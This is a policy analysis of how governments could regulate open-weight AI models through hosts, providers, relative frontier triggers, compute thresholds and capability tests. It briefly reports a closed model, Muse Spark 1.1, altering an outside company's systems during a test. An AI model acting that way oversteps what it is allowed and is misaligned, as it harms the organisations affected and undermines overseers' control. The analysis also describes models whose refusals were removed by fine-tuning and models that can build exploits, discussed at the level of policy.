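Once a developer has published a model, the most visible targets for regulation are the websites that host its files. A law could require these sites to remove a dangerous model, check the identity of people who download certain weights, or keep safety documents attached to every copy. The largest host is Hugging Face, an American company that Nvidia is buying. Ordering it to take down a model could quickly remove the most convenient source.

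The site's current contents suggest how much work this would involve. Petropoulos and colleagues found thousands of versions of advanced models on Hugging Face whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, including hundreds based on gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues cite a study which found that the original model's use restrictions often don't carry over when people upload altered copies. A rule that only required the site to respond to complaints about named models would miss copies under new names.

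Nvidia's purchase of the site could make enforcement there stricter or looser. Nvidia profits from the spread of open-weight models, so it has little commercial reason to police the site strictly. But it is also a large American company with much to lose by ignoring a legal order.

Identity checks would deter some casual misuse but would considerably burden ordinary users. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to verify who their users are, which would destroy the core of open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. A narrower rule could require checks only for models that failed a safety test, but it would still not bind foreign model-sharing sites such as China's ModelScope.

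### Companies that run models for others

Some companies run open-weight models and sell access to them. These inference providers have much the same control over their customers as closed developers do, so a regulator could hold them to the same duties.

Cloud companies that rent out bare machines know who pays for the chips but may not know which model the customer has loaded. A government could require them to verify customers who rent large clusters. Requiring them to inspect what those customers run as well would take away the privacy that led many hospitals and banks to choose open weights.

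Legal liability could make hosts stricter, perhaps too strict. The Trump administration considered an executive order imposing liability for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security. Unless such an order defined what a careful host should do, the safest response for hosts would be to drop all Chinese models, including the harmless ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), from a newsletter on Chinese technology, found no blanket ban by mid-October.

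Controls on hosts matter most for the largest models, because few people own enough hardware to run a trillion-parameter model. A determined group can still use a foreign provider, buy its own machines or steal a cloud account.

### Whether a government could enforce a ban

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks these points of control are strong enough to enforce a ban. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was writing about a voluntary American review of new models that apparently excludes open-weight ones. He finds the exclusion illogical. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. He sees no reason for a decision to publish to excuse Meta from testing the newer model just as rigorously.

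MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but would ban any model that failed its safety assessment. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom he quotes, considers such bans futile because weights spread worldwide within minutes of publication. Like Amodei, Peng expects a ban to restrict mainly law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that people have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a cloud service like Amazon's, and American law applies to both. He expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies and users would avoid them. He compares such a ban to laws on guns and copyright, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

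Peng is roughly right about the speed. A server with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, which is common in data centres, could copy Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes in about 21 minutes. A home user with a 100-megabit-per-second connection would need about 35 hours. A government that acted within a day might stop many home users from getting the largest models, but other servers would already have copies. Smaller models would spread much faster.

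Copyright law is a better comparison than gun law, because somebody has to manufacture and transport each gun, while copying a file costs almost nothing. Copyright law has never eliminated pirated films, but it makes them less convenient and keeps reputable companies from offering them. A ban on a published model would probably work the same way. It could reduce misuse by people who act on impulse or lack technical skill, because they are the most likely to depend on a well-known site. It would do little to stop an espionage group with its own servers.

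A ban that stops most people from using a model works better against some dangers than others. If the model makes fraud easier for thousands of amateurs, such a ban could prevent much of the harm. It offers much less protection against biological weapons, because a single group with one copy of the model might be able to build such a weapon.

A ban is far stronger if the government imposes it before the weights are published, when no copies are in circulation. But the government can do this only if it has authority over the developer, and MacCarthy accepts that developers, computing facilities and customers abroad are the real obstacle for the United States. He proposes cooperating with China on narrow technical dangers, as the two countries already do against child abuse networks and online scam centres. He would also make compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling any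 model in the United States. This would put pressure on Chinese companies that earn money from American customers, but less on a developer that gives its weights away and has no American sales.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) takes a position between Peng's and MacCarthy's. It argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are one such chokepoint, since governments can count and track hardware far more easily than files.

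### People who modify models

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and sells the result is about as easy to regulate as any other software company. Regulators could require it to repeat the safety tests, because even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's safeguards. European guidance already treats some who modify a model as developers in their own right if they significantly change its abilities or risks.

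Deciding which changes count is difficult. A threshold based on computing power would exempt the retraining that removes refusals, because it needs little computation, though it may increase the danger more than a computationally intensive improvement in translation. A threshold based on risk would cover this retraining, but then every hobbyist would have to work out whether a small change had made the model dangerous. One solution would be to exempt private experiments and apply the duty when somebody publishes or sells the altered model.

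Many uploaders are anonymous, so rules are hard to enforce against them. Researchers can sometimes infer which original model a copy descends from, or recognise it by marks in the weights, but Tse and colleagues report that people can defeat both methods with some effort. Even when these methods work, they identify the original model but not the person who altered it. They would still help a hosting site find renamed copies of a model it had agreed to remove.

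### Businesses and private users

Many businesses use open-weight models, but most of them can be identified. SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* reports that Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed running Chinese open-weight models in their products or operations. A government could require such companies to record which models they use, test them for their intended purpose, report serious incidents and install corrected versions.

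These duties would mainly prevent accidents. When many companies build on the same few models, a flaw in one model can cause failures in all the products built on it. The developer of an open-weight model may not know whom to warn. GLM-5.2's licence requires no registration, according to SAN, so Z.ai has no complete list of the businesses that rely on the model. A public register of serious flaws in widely used models would help, as long as companies knew which models their suppliers' software used.

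None of this would constrain people who set out to cause harm. Someone who runs a model on a home computer has no provider to monitor their prompts and no employer to keep records. A government could in theory ban possession of particular weights, but to enforce the ban it would need intrusive searches that it could rarely justify without evidence of another crime. It can more easily prosecute people for any hacking, fraud or abuse they commit with the model.

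Prosecution comes too late to prevent a catastrophe, so governments also need controls on the materials and systems an attack requires. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend screening DNA orders, as Toner does, and raising security standards for infrastructure such as power grids. Governments can regulate DNA suppliers and grid operators because they have addresses, licences and staff, and these organisations can take precautions whether an attacker uses an open-weight model, a closed one or no AI at all.

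## Rules triggered by closeness to the frontier

A government that knows which companies it can regulate still has to decide which of their models its rules should cover. One option is a relative trigger, which applies a rule to a model based on how it compares with other models. Seger's remark to Time implies such a trigger. Officials in Washington and Beijing have since built such comparisons into a testing programme and two sets of export controls. The comparisons don't all work in the same direction, and under one American rule, better open-weight models would have led to fewer controls.

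### The White House's review of new models

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme that lets AI companies give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials presented the finished framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 4 August, but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the framework covers models that are closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the review, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it.

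The framework's trigger for closed models is already relative. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework. A closed model a year behind the frontier could therefore go unreviewed even if it were good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the ability that alarmed officials when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, however capable they are. On 12 August an official told WIRED that the government would include them once they reached the frontier, so their exemption would depend on how far they trail closed models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, had reported a week earlier that officials were considering including them. It is unclear whether the administration has made this change, because the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing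 AI models remains hidden* (2026).

An extension would need to define reaching the frontier. If a model had to match the best closed model in every important skill, open-weight models might never qualify, because they could stay a few months behind indefinitely. If matching it in one skill were enough, Moonshot's Kimi K3 might have qualified in July 2026 because of its skill at office work, while remaining far behind in hacking, the skill the review is mostly about.

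The review would also have to happen before publication. Amazon or Meta might agree to that, but Chinese developers have less reason to. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Kyle Chan of Brookings pointed out in the same article that the best open models are largely the best Chinese ones. A voluntary review that covered open-weight models only at the frontier would therefore apply mainly to Chinese developers, who are the least likely to take part.

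### China's draft and the world's top ten

China has more power over the developers of these models. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The proposal would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17. The consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a law firm note dated 3 December, still described the controls as proposals.

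Exporters have already had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, including exports they had begun but not completed, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The ministry learns from registration what companies are exporting, but this duty is separate from the proposed bans and licences.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the technologies China would ban. The list includes AI that generates malicious code and helps it escape detection, if the AI meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps people discover software flaws would require a licence if it met other conditions. These controls depend on what the technology can do, so they would apply no matter how far Chinese models trailed American ones.

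The draft also contains a relative trigger for large models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporting a model's weights, source code or other core technology would require a licence if the model passed a threshold for training compute or size, or had "global leading" ability. A model counts as "global leading" if it ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations by mainstream testers or large industry platforms. The ranking can cover overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or something else. The draft does not name a ranking body, and existing ones often rank models differently.

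The top-ten test could therefore cover far more than ten models. If one evaluator published a separate list for each of the five named measures and no model appeared twice, the lists would contain 50 models, though only the Chinese ones would need a licence. ChinaTalk notes that the usage ranking could bring in weaker models. Including them might sometimes help, since the DeepSeek Flash models popular with ARTEX's users are more likely to rank highly for usage than for ability.

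But the draft would do little about models that anyone can already download, because it excludes technology that is already public. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft also excludes access through APIs, although deploying a covered model overseas would count as an export. The government also plans streamlined procedures for open-source AI, such as automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

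The draft is less clear about publishing new weights. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the promised automatic licences as exemptions before the final rules exist.

The top-ten test is awkward for open-weight models because public rankings come after release, and nobody can count how often people use a model before they have it. If a developer first releases a model as a download, its weights will already be public when it enters the top ten, and the controls don't cover public technology. The test could work before the weights are published if the developer first offered the model through an API, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

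ChinaTalk regards the controls on frontier models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property. A relative trigger suits that purpose, because a country gains little from guarding technology that its competitors have surpassed. It is less suitable for preventing harm, because a model that can break into a power company is still dangerous after better models appear. The commerce ministry also cited the risk of attacks on infrastructure, which the draft's controls on hacking technology address more directly.

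### How Chinese developers changed their releases

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that several Chinese companies released models with weaker offensive hacking abilities in the weeks after the draft appeared. Tencent reduced these abilities in its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

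The draft may not have caused these changes. In August, two months before the draft, Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. CrowdStrike's October report on attacks with DeepSeek's model gave developers another reason for caution, and in early November China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' hacking and biological abilities would become strong enough for people to do real harm with them. Alibaba may simply want customers to pay for its own service.

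The companies' choices fit different parts of the draft. Weakening a model's offensive skills makes it less likely to fall under the proposed ban on attack technology. Keeping the weights private and selling access through an API avoids the need for a licence to export a leading model. If other developers copied Alibaba, the best open-weight models would fall further behind closed ones. A rule triggered by closeness to the frontier can therefore widen the gap that determines whether it applies.

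A general ranking is also a poor guide to danger. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-ranked open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index even though Moonshot had reduced its offensive abilities. A rule based on that index would not reward Moonshot for making the model safer, and would be more lenient toward a lower-ranked model with better hacking skills. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training was a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but not perfect.

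### An export rule that loosened as open models improved

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, the first American export control on model weights, in its last days in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of certain closed models abroad, but not published weights. The rule exempted companies from 18 allied countries if the companies met security conditions.

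The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. It did this by raising the compute threshold. Let N be the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published model, judged by a combination of common benchmarks. The rule covered a closed model only if its training used at least T operations:

T = max(10²⁶, N)

When the Bureau issued the rule, it knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, so T began at that figure. If someone later published an open-weight model that would take 4 × 10²⁶ operations to match, a closed model trained on 3 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence, even though neither it nor its developer had changed. The National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) describes the threshold as floating upwards with published models.

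The diffusion rule's exemption for closed models weaker than the best open-weight model makes sense for preventing theft. As the Bureau explained, a hostile state has no reason to steal a closed model if it can download a better one. But if open-weight models had caught up with closed ones, the rule would have covered almost nothing, just when the most powerful weights were available to everyone. Seger thought regulators would have to worry more about open models then, but the rule would have loosened controls on closed models and left open ones uncontrolled.

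The Bureau had considered the risk from open weights but exempted them, partly because the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and partly because it judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks "for now". It expected to monitor those risks and reconsider, but no particular change in the gap between open and closed models would have ended the exemption automatically.

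*The Open Weight Paradox*, an article on the LessWrong forum, criticises the rule for controlling weights and then exempting most of them, which it compares to guarding a factory while posting the blueprints online. The criticism is fair if the aim was to keep powerful AI from hostile states, since those states could still use the best open-weight models. It is weaker if the aim was to protect the few closed models that were better than anything published. The article also notes that the government had few alternatives, because published weights are hard to control and American courts have protected computer code as speech.

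Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule that month. So nobody found out whether officials could keep N up to date, or how developers would have responded to a threshold that rose whenever someone published a better model.

### When the gap and the danger disagree

A rule meant to prevent harm should apply to models that can do serious harm. Suppose that a relative trigger covers open-weight models only when they are close to the frontier, and that regulators know the level at which an open-weight model becomes dangerous. The trigger then gives these results:

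| | Best open-weight model below the dangerous level | Best open-weight model above the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | The rule restricts a harmless model | The rule covers a dangerous model |
| Wide gap | The rule leaves a harmless model alone | The rule exempts a dangerous model |

A rule triggered by closeness to the frontier works when the gap is narrow and the model is dangerous, or when the gap is wide and the model is harmless. But it also covers harmless models near the frontier and exempts dangerous ones far behind it, even if everyone measures the gap perfectly.

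The more serious mistake happens when open-weight models trail closed ones by a steady distance. In a hypothetical example, the best closed model scores 150 on an index like Epoch AI's, and the top score rises by 15 points a year, roughly the frontier's recent pace. Open-weight models trail by exactly six months, or 7.5 points. Models become dangerous at 160, but the rule covers open-weight models only when they are within 4 points of the best closed model, so it never applies to them, even after they pass 160.

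| Time from now | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Above the dangerous level? | Covered by the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 150 | 142.5 | No | No |
| 1 year | 165 | 157.5 | No | No |
| 2 years | 180 | 172.5 | Yes | No |
| 3 years | 195 | 187.5 | Yes | No |

The best open-weight model becomes dangerous after 14 months. After three years it is 27.5 points above the dangerous level, more than the distance between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5. The rule still exempts it, and would for as long as the gap lasted. GLM-5.3, with its browser exploits, came close to this situation in 2026.

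Suppose that closed models stop improving at 150 because their developers run out of ideas, money or chips, while open-weight models continue to improve at the same pace. Within three months the open-weight models come within 4 points of the closed ones, and the rule applies to them. After six months they reach 150, still 10 points below the dangerous level. Universities and small companies would have to follow rules written for dangerous models because closed models had stopped improving.

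Similarly, in July 2024, a rule triggered by the gap in points between open and closed models could have covered Llama 3.1 405B because the closed frontier had hardly moved. That month, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights.

A legislature could try to avoid these mistakes by combining the gap with a test for danger. If the rule covered only models that were both close to the frontier and dangerous, it would stop catching harmless models but would still exempt dangerous ones that trailed by six months. If either condition were enough, it would cover every dangerous model but also harmless ones near the frontier. A rule based on danger alone would be right for all four combinations of near or far and dangerous or harmless. The gap is therefore useful only to the extent that regulators can't measure danger directly, and with new abilities they often can't.

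### Ways to stay outside the trigger

A developer can avoid a relative trigger by publishing a model just outside its range. If the rules applied to models within 4 points of the frontier, a developer could release one 5 points behind and let users narrow the gap through fine-tuning. The diffusion rule would have left room for this by allowing further training on a published model without a licence, up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of a reference amount of training, whichever was higher. Undoing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

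Developers could also avoid the rules by specialising. If a regulator averaged scores across five skills, a model that matched the best closed models at hacking but trailed them by 10 points in each of the other four skills would be 8 points behind overall and escape a 4-point limit. Testing each skill separately would prevent this, but each additional skill would make the rules more likely to cover a harmless model, as with China's top-ten test.

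Developers could also avoid such a rule by timing their releases. If it covered models within 7 points of the best closed model on Epoch's index, Moonshot could have avoided it in April 2026 by delaying Kimi K2.6 for three days, until GPT-5.5 Pro had widened the gap. A regulator could measure the gap on the day a developer applies to publish, but developers would then try to apply just after a major closed release.

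ChinaTalk expects China's draft to instead give developers an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final, because it excludes technology that is already public. Developers could also keep later models just below two trillion parameters, since they choose how large to make them.

Closed developers could influence the trigger too. A closed developer that withheld its best model would keep the visible frontier low, which could bring open competitors under the rule, and releasing the model could free them from it. Under the diffusion rule, a company could have removed the licence requirement from its own weaker closed models by publishing the weights of a strong enough one. Companies would usually have better reasons for such decisions, but a rule that depends on competitors' products lets every company somewhat influence how the law treats the others.

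### A frontier that developers can't see

An open-weight developer may not know where the frontier is, because the best closed models are not always public. For example, a rule might cover models that score within 25 percentage points of the frontier. On CAISI's July test of exploit-building, that rule would have covered GLM-5.2 if the regulator counted only models on general sale, but not if it also counted the restricted Mythos Preview.

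Counting restricted models gives officials a more accurate picture of what AI can do. Under the White House framework, they could also count models that companies had submitted but not yet released. But an open-weight developer could not then work out whether its own model was covered, so the regulator would have to tell it privately and early enough to plan its release.

The White House's secrecy makes this harder. Under the June order, the benchmarking process for cyber capabilities is classified, and the framework is unpublished. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports criticism from smaller laboratories and from Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency to run oversight in public. Semafor's *View* is more sympathetic, arguing that the review is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on what is coming,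 including offensive hacking abilities that officials would want to keep private anyway.

Secrecy is easier to justify when the government only gathers information from volunteers. If the framework decided which open-weight models companies could publish, developers would need to know the test and have a way to challenge the result.

Slow measurement is also a bigger problem for open-weight models than for closed ones. If officials discover a month after release that a model was closer to the frontier than they had thought, its developer can still restrict access if the model is closed, but not if the weights are already public. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported in August that officials were still working on testing standards. Even with finished standards, evaluators can disagree by several months about how far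 the same model trails the frontier, so a regulator using a relative trigger would need a wide safety margin, which would subject more harmless models to the rules.

### Why regulators might still watch the frontier first

The best defence of relative triggers is that governments can't test every model. Hugging Face hosts far more than officials could examine, and testing one seriously may take weeks of adversarial fine-tuning. Focusing on the most capable models reduces the work to a few releases a month. It also leaves nearly all developers unaffected, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considered an advantage of its own rule.

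New abilities at the frontier are also the least understood, because nobody has yet seen how people misuse them or which defences work. The Bureau hoped that releasing advanced weights in stages would give people time to understand each generation and develop protections before the weights spread. A model six months behind is better understood, because researchers have already studied closed models with similar abilities.

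A relative trigger also stays current without new legislation, because "the most capable models" always refers to the latest ones. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" the government finished making it, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. He was defending a flexible, voluntary framework and was exaggerating, but a fixed number can become outdated within a year or two.

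These are good reasons to test frontier models first, but much weaker reasons to exempt the models behind them. There may still be no adequate defence against an older, better-understood ability, such as helping to engineer viruses. An open-weight model with that ability also lacks the monitoring and account controls of the closed model that researchers studied.

Testing frontier models makes later models easier to check. To find out that Mythos Preview could build browser exploits, testers had to look for an ability that no earlier model had shown so strongly. Once they knew about it, they could run the same 41-flaw test on each new open-weight model before publication, without repeating the whole investigation. A government could therefore use closeness to the frontier to decide which models to investigate in depth, and keep a list of the dangerous abilities it finds. It would then check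 every sufficiently capable open-weight model for those abilities, however far the model trailed the frontier.

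## Rules triggered by fixed thresholds

A rule that covers every sufficiently capable open-weight model, however far it trails the frontier, has to define "sufficiently capable". Legislators have mostly used training compute, which a developer knows before releasing a model, and some have added the developer's revenue. Other proposals would base the threshold on what a model can do in tests.

### The European Union's two levels

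The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can competently perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters, a thousandth the size of Kimi K2, takes roughly that many operations.

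*Article 53* of the Act gives developers of these models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight developers are exempt from the first two if their licence lets people freely use, modify and distribute the model and they publish information about its architecture and use. Exempt developers based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. The Commission limits these exemptions to models released without monetisation, so Mistral Medium 3.5, whose licence has a commercial restriction tied to revenue, would probably not qualify.

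All these exemptions end if a model poses "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, this means the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Recital 104* explains that an open-source licence is then not enough to exempt the model from the Act's obligations. The developer must test the model adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

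The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. This notice is especially useful for open-weight models, because officials can learn about a model before its developer releases the weights.

The European test depends partly on the gap, even though its threshold is a fixed number. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ operations can argue that the model lacks these capabilities, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. An open-weight developer six months behind the frontier could try this argument, while the leading closed developers could not. The Act doesn't specify how far behind a model must be for the argument to succeed.

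A study for the Commission's research centre, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes combining scores from a varied set of benchmarks into a few measures of general ability, then using those to identify models with high-impact capabilities. This would measure ability more directly than counting operations does, but a model with an average general score could still be unusually good at hacking.

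### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet the Act's duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code encourages safeguards before publication, clear documentation and warnings to companies that will build on the model, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release.

The Code's chapter on safety and security also relies on comparisons between models. Independent experts normally have to evaluate a model with systemic risk, but not if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. To claim this, the developer must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must do at most negligibly better on relevant tests, and must not differ in design, safeguards or use in ways likely to increase the risk. An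 open-weight developer could hardly choose a closed model as its reference, since the closed model's monitoring is an important difference. It could choose its own previous open-weight model, if the new one was no more dangerous.

A developer following the Code does not have to protect a model's weights from theft if anyone can download a more capable model. The American diffusion rule lifted export controls on weaker closed models for the same reason. The Code's exemption carries less risk because it removes only the security duty, so the developer must still assess what the model could do.

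### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *KI-Angriffe* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026), a German news report. Because of the fixed amount, a small open-weight developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it.

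The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data went to about 20. TVN24's Polish report *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* adds that the recipients included Chinese companies as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, but does not make clear whether any Chinese company received the safety questions.

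If a developer's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. For an open-weight model, it could download the weights and test altered versions without the developer's help. The office may be limited more by staff than by access, since the evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Companies that build on a model can complain to the European Commission if they think the developer has broken the rules, which may help the office find problems.

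### Compute and revenue in American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set their compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. In California, developers above that threshold with annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents. New York amended its law to follow California's closely, with the same compute and revenue thresholds.

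Neither law has separate rules for open weights. Under SB 53, making a model available for others to use, modify or copy counts as deploying it, so a developer that publishes weights has to produce the same reports as one that launches a paid service. Both are mainly transparency laws, and neither requires a model to pass an outside test before release.

In practice, the revenue test affects open-weight developers differently, because a company that gives its weights away may earn little from a model that millions of people use. Revenue is a fair measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor measure of how much harm its model could do. Amazon and Meta would exceed the limit because of their other businesses, while a specialist laboratory with an equally capable open-weight model might not.

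### Which of these laws would cover GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, published in August 2026, is a natural model for a safety law to cover because of its skill at building browser exploits.

| Rule | Test | Result for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, basic duties | More than 10²³ operations; available in the EU | Almost certainly covered |
| EU, open-source exemptions | Free licence, required information public, no systemic risk | Depends on the licence and the next row |
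| EU, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Compute unknown; the Commission could designate it |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Compute unknown; revenue unknown |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million; from January 2027 | Compute unknown; revenue unknown |

The basic European duties apply even though Z.ai is in China, because the European Commission counts offering a model for download as placing it on the market. They applied from the day of release, but developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as the original DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

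A rough calculation helps with the unknown compute. The number of operations in the main training run is approximately:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Very large models usually use only some of their parameters for each token. One that uses 40 billion per token would pass the European threshold after training on about 42 trillion tokens and the American one after about 420 trillion. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. Post-training counts too, and if it used as much compute as the main run, 21 trillion tokens in the main run would be enough to pass the European threshold. A model of this size could therefore fall on either side of the European threshold, but would probably be well below the American one.

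GLM-5.3 could thus fall below all three compute thresholds for frontier models despite its hacking ability. The Commission might still cover it by designating it, but only if the Commission judged it equivalent to the most advanced models in capability or impact. Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind those models in hacking. A fixed compute threshold and a relative trigger can therefore both miss the same model.

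### Thresholds based on ability

Testing for the dangerous ability itself would avoid this problem. In its July statement, Anthropic proposed testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover cyber and biological risks, and alignment problems, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Amodei also welcomed industry proposals that would ignore a model's country of origin and exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He thought the idea was close to a consensus, but the White House framework released to companies a week later left out open-weight models.

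Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "sufficiently capable" means, and Anthropic's statement gives no figure. A regulator can't tell whether a model is capable enough to need testing without first testing it in some way. It could use compute or a general benchmark to decide which models get a quick check for known dangers, and reserve weeks of adversarial fine-tuning for those that show dangerous capabilities in that check. A company that builds models specialised for hacking would need to report them even if they were small.

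Özcan and colleagues would use the results to decide how open a release can be, allowing more openness as developers provide better evidence of safety. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, credentialed researchers could download it through a verified-access programme, like those that protect medical data in the UK Biobank. Other researchers could use the model in a controlled environment, or "sandbox", without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

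The proposal preserves more research than a choice between publishing and withholding. Its weak point is the verified download, because one leak makes the model public for good. If, for illustration, each approved laboratory had a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 20 laboratories and about 63% with 200. Meta's first Llama model leaked within about a week of its release to approved researchers in 2023. A sandbox is safer for a model above a danger threshold, though researchers who need to alter the weights would lose some freedom.

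Shared thresholds would also stop each company from choosing its own. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's updated R1, an open-weight model, scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. They acknowledge that those benchmarks didn't measure the risk Anthropic was worried about, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But no common rule required anyone to check before DeepSeek published it.

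### Compute as a proxy for danger

Compute becomes a worse measure of danger as methods improve. Suppose, as before, that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year. If the first closed model with a dangerous ability took C operations to train, a threshold of T covers an open-weight model that matches it L months later only if:

C × 10^(−L/12) > T

If C is 5 × 10²⁵ and T is the European threshold of 10²⁵, the law covers the first open-weight model with the ability only if the lag is shorter than 8.4 months. If distillation halves the compute the follower needs, the lag has to be shorter than 4.8 months. These numbers are illustrative, but in general a fixed compute threshold covers open-weight models more reliably when the lag is short. Whatever the lag, later models with the same ability will eventually fall below the threshold.

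The threshold also covers more models as companies spend more on training. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. Experts and governments had urged the Commission to update it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year, but the legal text in force in late July still had the 2023 figure.

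Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", but experts could reasonably disagree about whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. The Commission would raise it to limit the duties to frontier models, or lower it to keep covering a particular dangerous ability, because developers can reach that ability with less compute each year. If the Commission raises the threshold as the frontier advances, it will gradually exempt open-weight models that trail behind, just as a relative trigger would.

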